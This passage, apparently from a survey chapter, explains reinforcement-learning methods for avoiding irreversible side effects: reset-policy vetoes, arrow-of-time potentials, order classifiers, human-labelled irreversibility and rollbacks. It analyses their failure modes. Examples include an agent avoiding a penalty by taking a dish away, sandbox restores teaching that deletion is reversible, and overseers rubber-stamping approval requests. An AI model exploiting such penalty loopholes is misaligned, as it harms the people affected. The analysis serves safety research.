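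The reset policy also has a veto. Before the agent carries out an action $a$ in state $s$, it checks the value that the reset policy expects afterwards, and it proceeds only if

$$Q_{reset}(s,a) > Q_{min}.$$

If the reset reward is 1 for success and 0 otherwise, this value is roughly the probability that the reset will succeed. When it falls below the threshold $Q_{min}$, the agent drops the action and starts to reset. The threshold works like Moldovan and Abbeel's safety level, except that the agent learns the probability instead of calculating it from a model. As the reset policy improves, the agent may go to places it had to avoid earlier.

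In a small gridworld with squares the agent could not leave, raising $Q_{min}$ from 0 to 0.4 cut the number of times a person would have had to step in by 78%, without increasing the steps needed to solve the task. In another gridworld with two equally rewarding goals, the veto kept the agent out of the one it could not leave. Eysenbach and colleagues also tested the method on simulated robots, including one that pushed a puck it could knock out of reach and another that ran near a cliff. Both robots earned at least as much reward as with ordinary training and needed fewer manual resets.

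The value function of an untrained reset policy is unreliable for states it has never seen. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore train several copies of the value function from different random starting points and use their disagreement as a measure of uncertainty. A pessimistic agent stops if any copy gives a value below the threshold, and an optimistic one stops only if they all do. They expected a pessimistic agent to need fewer resets but explore less, because an agent that avoids all unfamiliar states never learns that most of them are harmless.

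Some mistakes still get through, so the agent calls for a person when its reset policy has failed $N$ times in a row. Repeated failure doesn't prove that a return is impossible, since the agent may not be skilled enough yet. A large $N$ avoids needless calls, but a stranded agent spends longer learning nothing.

As a way to prevent side effects such as broken vases, the method has the same faults as the unreachability penalty with a starting-state baseline. Eysenbach and colleagues also assume that the agent can return from at least one of the best outcomes of its task, which excludes tasks such as making an omelette, where success requires an irreversible action. The method also depends heavily on the reset reward. In the running experiments, this reward was high whenever the robot stood upright, so broken objects around the robot would not lower it.

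### An arrow of time

Breakages also leave a statistical trace in recordings. Anyone shown two photographs of a room, one with a whole vase and one with shards, can guess which came first. Rahaman, Wolf and colleagues (2019), in *Learning the Arrow of Time*, train a neural network to give each state a number $h(s)$, called a potential, that tends to rise as time passes. The network sees recordings of an agent acting at random, with no rewards and no labels. Training maximises the average rise from one state to the next, and a regulariser, an extra term that discourages large values or large jumps, keeps the numbers finite. The agent then receives

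$$\hat{r}_t = r_t - \beta \max\big(h(s_t) - h(s_{t-1}),\ 0\big).$$

A random walker goes from the door to the window about as often as it goes back, so the measure should not penalize walking around. It should penalize breaking a vase, because the recordings never show a broken vase becoming whole again.

What the potential measures depends on the regulariser. With a penalty on the squared size of $h$, Rahaman and colleagues prove that a state's potential is proportional to the probability that the agent is there at the end of a recording minus the probability that it is there at the start. This can miss permanent losses in the middle of a recording. If every vase goes from whole to cracked to shattered to swept away, the potentials of these states are in the ratio $-1, 0, 0, 1$, so shattering a cracked vase incurs no penalty.

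Their other regulariser penalises the squared change in $h$ at each step, with a weight $\lambda$. Consider a vase that the recordings show breaking $f$ times and being mended $b$ times. If these two states are the only ones that matter, setting the derivative to zero gives a rise on breakage of

$$\Delta h = \frac{f-b}{2\lambda\,(f+b)}.$$

If the recordings never show a vase being mended, the rise is $1/(2\lambda)$, whether they show it breaking once or a thousand times. If breakages and repairs are equally common, the rise is 0. If most of the recordings come from a workshop that mends pottery, the rise is negative, and the agent could then break vases without penalty. Rahaman and colleagues call policies that produce such recordings "demonic" and give kintsugi, the Japanese craft of repairing broken pottery, as their example. They use random behaviour to avoid the problem, reasoning that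 nobody mends a vase by accident. But an agent acting at random breaks things and explores complicated environments badly.

One test of the method used a seven-by-seven world where each square holds a vase with probability 1/2. The network learned from 4,096 random recordings of 128 steps each. Its potential stayed level while the agent walked, and it rose by roughly the same amount each time a vase broke. The penalty for breaking a hundred vases would therefore be about a hundred times the penalty for breaking one. This avoids the shrinking penalty of relative reachability, and the method needs neither a table of pairs nor a simulator.

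In a further test, an agent with this penalty at $\beta = 4$ broke fewer vases than one without it, but it also reached its goal less often. This is partly because Rahaman and colleagues did not make sure that a vase-free path existed, but that cannot be the whole explanation. An agent lost 10 points for running out of time, plus 0.1 for each of the 30 steps, and 4 points for each vase it broke. An agent that had learned its reward well would therefore break one or two vases to reach the goal rather than run out of time.

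The potential tracks anything that changes steadily in one direction. When Rahaman and colleagues added a clock to the state, the network used it and the potential rose at every step, although most of the jumps from broken vases remained visible. Random noise did much less harm. The potential carried no useful information in a world without friction, where motion looks equally natural in reverse.

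The lack of a baseline is also a weakness. The penalty compares each state with the one before it, regardless of who caused the change. In the restaurant with the conveyor belt, the potential would rise when the customer ate the sushi, and the agent could avoid the penalty by taking the dish away. Rahaman and colleagues note that a comparison with a baseline needs a known causal model, but leaving out the model again gives the agent an incentive to interfere.

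### Which came first

Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues (2021), in *There Is No Turning Back*, use the order of events more directly. They train a classifier to predict which of two observations from an agent's recordings came first. If the classifier predicts the order with near certainty, something irreversible probably happened between the two. If its prediction is no better than chance, the agent has presumably moved between them in both directions. The training needs no human labels because every recording already contains the correct order.

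Reversibility-aware exploration uses the estimate to lower the agent's reward for actions that look irreversible, while reversibility-aware control uses it to reject such actions outright. The first is a penalty in the sense used so far. The second works like the veto in *Leave no Trace*, but without a reset policy to undo what the agent has done.

Two states may always occur in the same order even when the change between them is reversible. Suppose a delivery robot always drives from the door to its charger, and somebody carries it back each night. It has never driven from the charger to the door, so the classifier would be as certain that the trip is irreversible as it is about breaking the vase. More varied behaviour would correct this error, provided the robot can safely vary its behaviour around the vases.

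*Learning to Undo* also criticises training the classifier only on pairs of observations within a fixed window of time. If mending a vase takes 200 steps and the window covers 50, no pair shows a broken vase followed by a whole one, so the damage looks permanent. The paper's other criticism is that both uses of the estimate depend on a single threshold for the whole environment, which designers have to retune for each new environment.

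The classifier predicts the direction of a change but doesn't measure how much the change destroys, so breaking one vase and breaking a hundred can both get a score near 1.

### Paying for labels instead of breakages

A person can tell at a glance that a robot arm bolted to a table cannot retrieve a mug that has fallen on the floor. In *When to Ask for Help*, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues (2022) let the agent use such judgements but try to keep them few. They call a state irreversible if the agent cannot return from it to the region where it started.

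Labelling every step of a recording would take far too long, so the person uses binary search to find where the states become irreversible. This works because once the agent has entered an irreversible state, all later states are irreversible too, so a recording switches from reversible to irreversible at most once. The person labels the middle state. If it is reversible, any switch comes later, and if it is irreversible, the search continues in the earlier half. Each label halves what remains, so a recording of 200,000 steps needs about 18 labels.

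The labels are used to train a classifier, which lowers the agent's reward by treating any state it judges irreversible as if it gave slightly less than the environment's worst reward at every step from then on. The agent also asks for help when the classifier's estimated chance that the current state is reversible falls below one half. The person then resets the scene and labels the new recording in the same visit. Before the person arrives, the agent can take some random actions, which give the classifier more examples of stuck states. In the maze experiment, learning was slower without these actions.

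Xie and colleagues tested the method in simulation and averaged the results over five runs.

| Task | What the agent cannot undo | Labels used | Labels if every step needs one | Requests for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze | Falling into a trench | 3,260 | 200,000 | Resets on a fixed schedule |
| Moving a mug | Dropping it out of bounds | 1,021 | Not compared | 80 |
| Inserting a peg | Dropping it off the table | 2,083 | Not compared | 124 |
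| Running at a set speed | Landing on its back | 8,748 | 3,000,000 | About 750 |

On the mug and peg tasks, both *Leave no Trace* and reversibility-aware exploration needed considerably more resets than Xie and colleagues' method. Xie and colleagues had added a rule to reversibility-aware exploration that used its own classifier to decide when to request help, so the comparison suggests that a few thousand human labels are more useful than a large amount of unlabelled data on the order of events. On the running task, their method needed about as many resets as a version that received the true label at every step.

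The classifier in the maze correctly marked the route to the goal as reversible, but it marked almost everything else as irreversible, including places the agent could easily have left. This error helped with the task by keeping the agent on its route. An impact measure with the same error would penalize harmless detours, including the one around the vase.

Xie and colleagues also prove a limit on how much a faulty classifier can cost. If its error is at most $e$, the learned policy falls short of the best one by no more than

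$$\frac{2e\,(R_{max} - R_{min} + \epsilon)}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $R_{max}$ and $R_{min}$ are the highest and lowest rewards and $\epsilon$ is the extra penalty for irreversible states. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a small $\epsilon$, this is 20,000 times the error times the range of rewards. Total reward can only vary by 100 times that range, so the guarantee says nothing unless the error is below about 0.5%.

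The method fails for an agent that has to break eggs, because Xie and colleagues assume that the best behaviour stays among reversible states. After the first egg breaks, every state is irreversible and earns the same minimum reward, so the agent has no reason to avoid breaking the vase. The binary search would not detect the broken vase either, because it looks for a single switch from reversible to irreversible, and that switch happened when the egg broke. The method also mislabels states if a passer-by puts the mug back on the table. A label of "reversible" after that moment would apply to all earlier states, including those with the mug on the floor.

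Asking about each object separately could fix part of this problem, and would take about 18 labels per object for a long recording. Someone would then have to list the objects, and the labeler would have to be able to see them.

### Rolling back and asking first

Xie and colleagues point out that most research on learning without resets assumes a fully reversible environment. Some recent work drops that assumption. *REVERSAL-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark for agents that learn without resets, has a reversibility axis and a reset oracle to measure a "cliff" in this kind of learning.

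*Learning to Undo* replaces the order classifier with an estimate of reversibility that the agent updates as it acts. It also replaces the fixed window with a horizon of $K$ steps, which designers can lengthen without retraining a classifier. The method uses the estimate to compute a penalty, which the full version applies only when an action's value crosses a threshold. It also includes an explicit rollback so that a bad step does not distort what the agent learns next.

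A rollback requires a saved earlier state. A game has one, and a computer's disk may have a snapshot, but a kitchen has neither. Even on a computer, a rollback restores only what the operator controls, such as a deleted file. It cannot recover a payment, because the money is now in somebody else's account, or unsend a message, because the recipient can still read it.

The insurance scheme for software agents described earlier counts only irreversible changes as side effects, so deleting a file that has a backup would usually not count. The scheme relies on a written contract, not a learned classifier or a reachability penalty.

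An agent has to check payments and messages before it sends them. In *When to Ask for Help*, the agent asks for help based on the state it is already in, which works when somebody can fix the result, for example by picking up a mug. *Leave no Trace* evaluates an action before the agent takes it, and designers could adapt it so that the agent asks a person to confirm the actions it would otherwise refuse.

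Irreversible actions are hard to flag without many false alarms because they are rare. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of an agent's actions is irreversible, and that a classifier catches 99% of those while wrongly flagging 2% of the rest. In 10,000 actions, it would correctly flag about 10 and raise about 200 false alarms. If a person is asked to approve each flagged action, only about 1 request in 21 would involve an irreversible one, and a person who has approved the previous 20 may well approve it without reading it.

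Training conditions can also lead a software agent to treat an irreversible action as reversible. Developers normally let such agents practise in a sandbox, a sealed copy of a computer system that they restore after each run. If an agent can trigger the restore itself during practice, it will see deleted files come back every time. Any of the estimates above would then rate deletion as reversible, and the agent would keep that rating on a machine with no backup.
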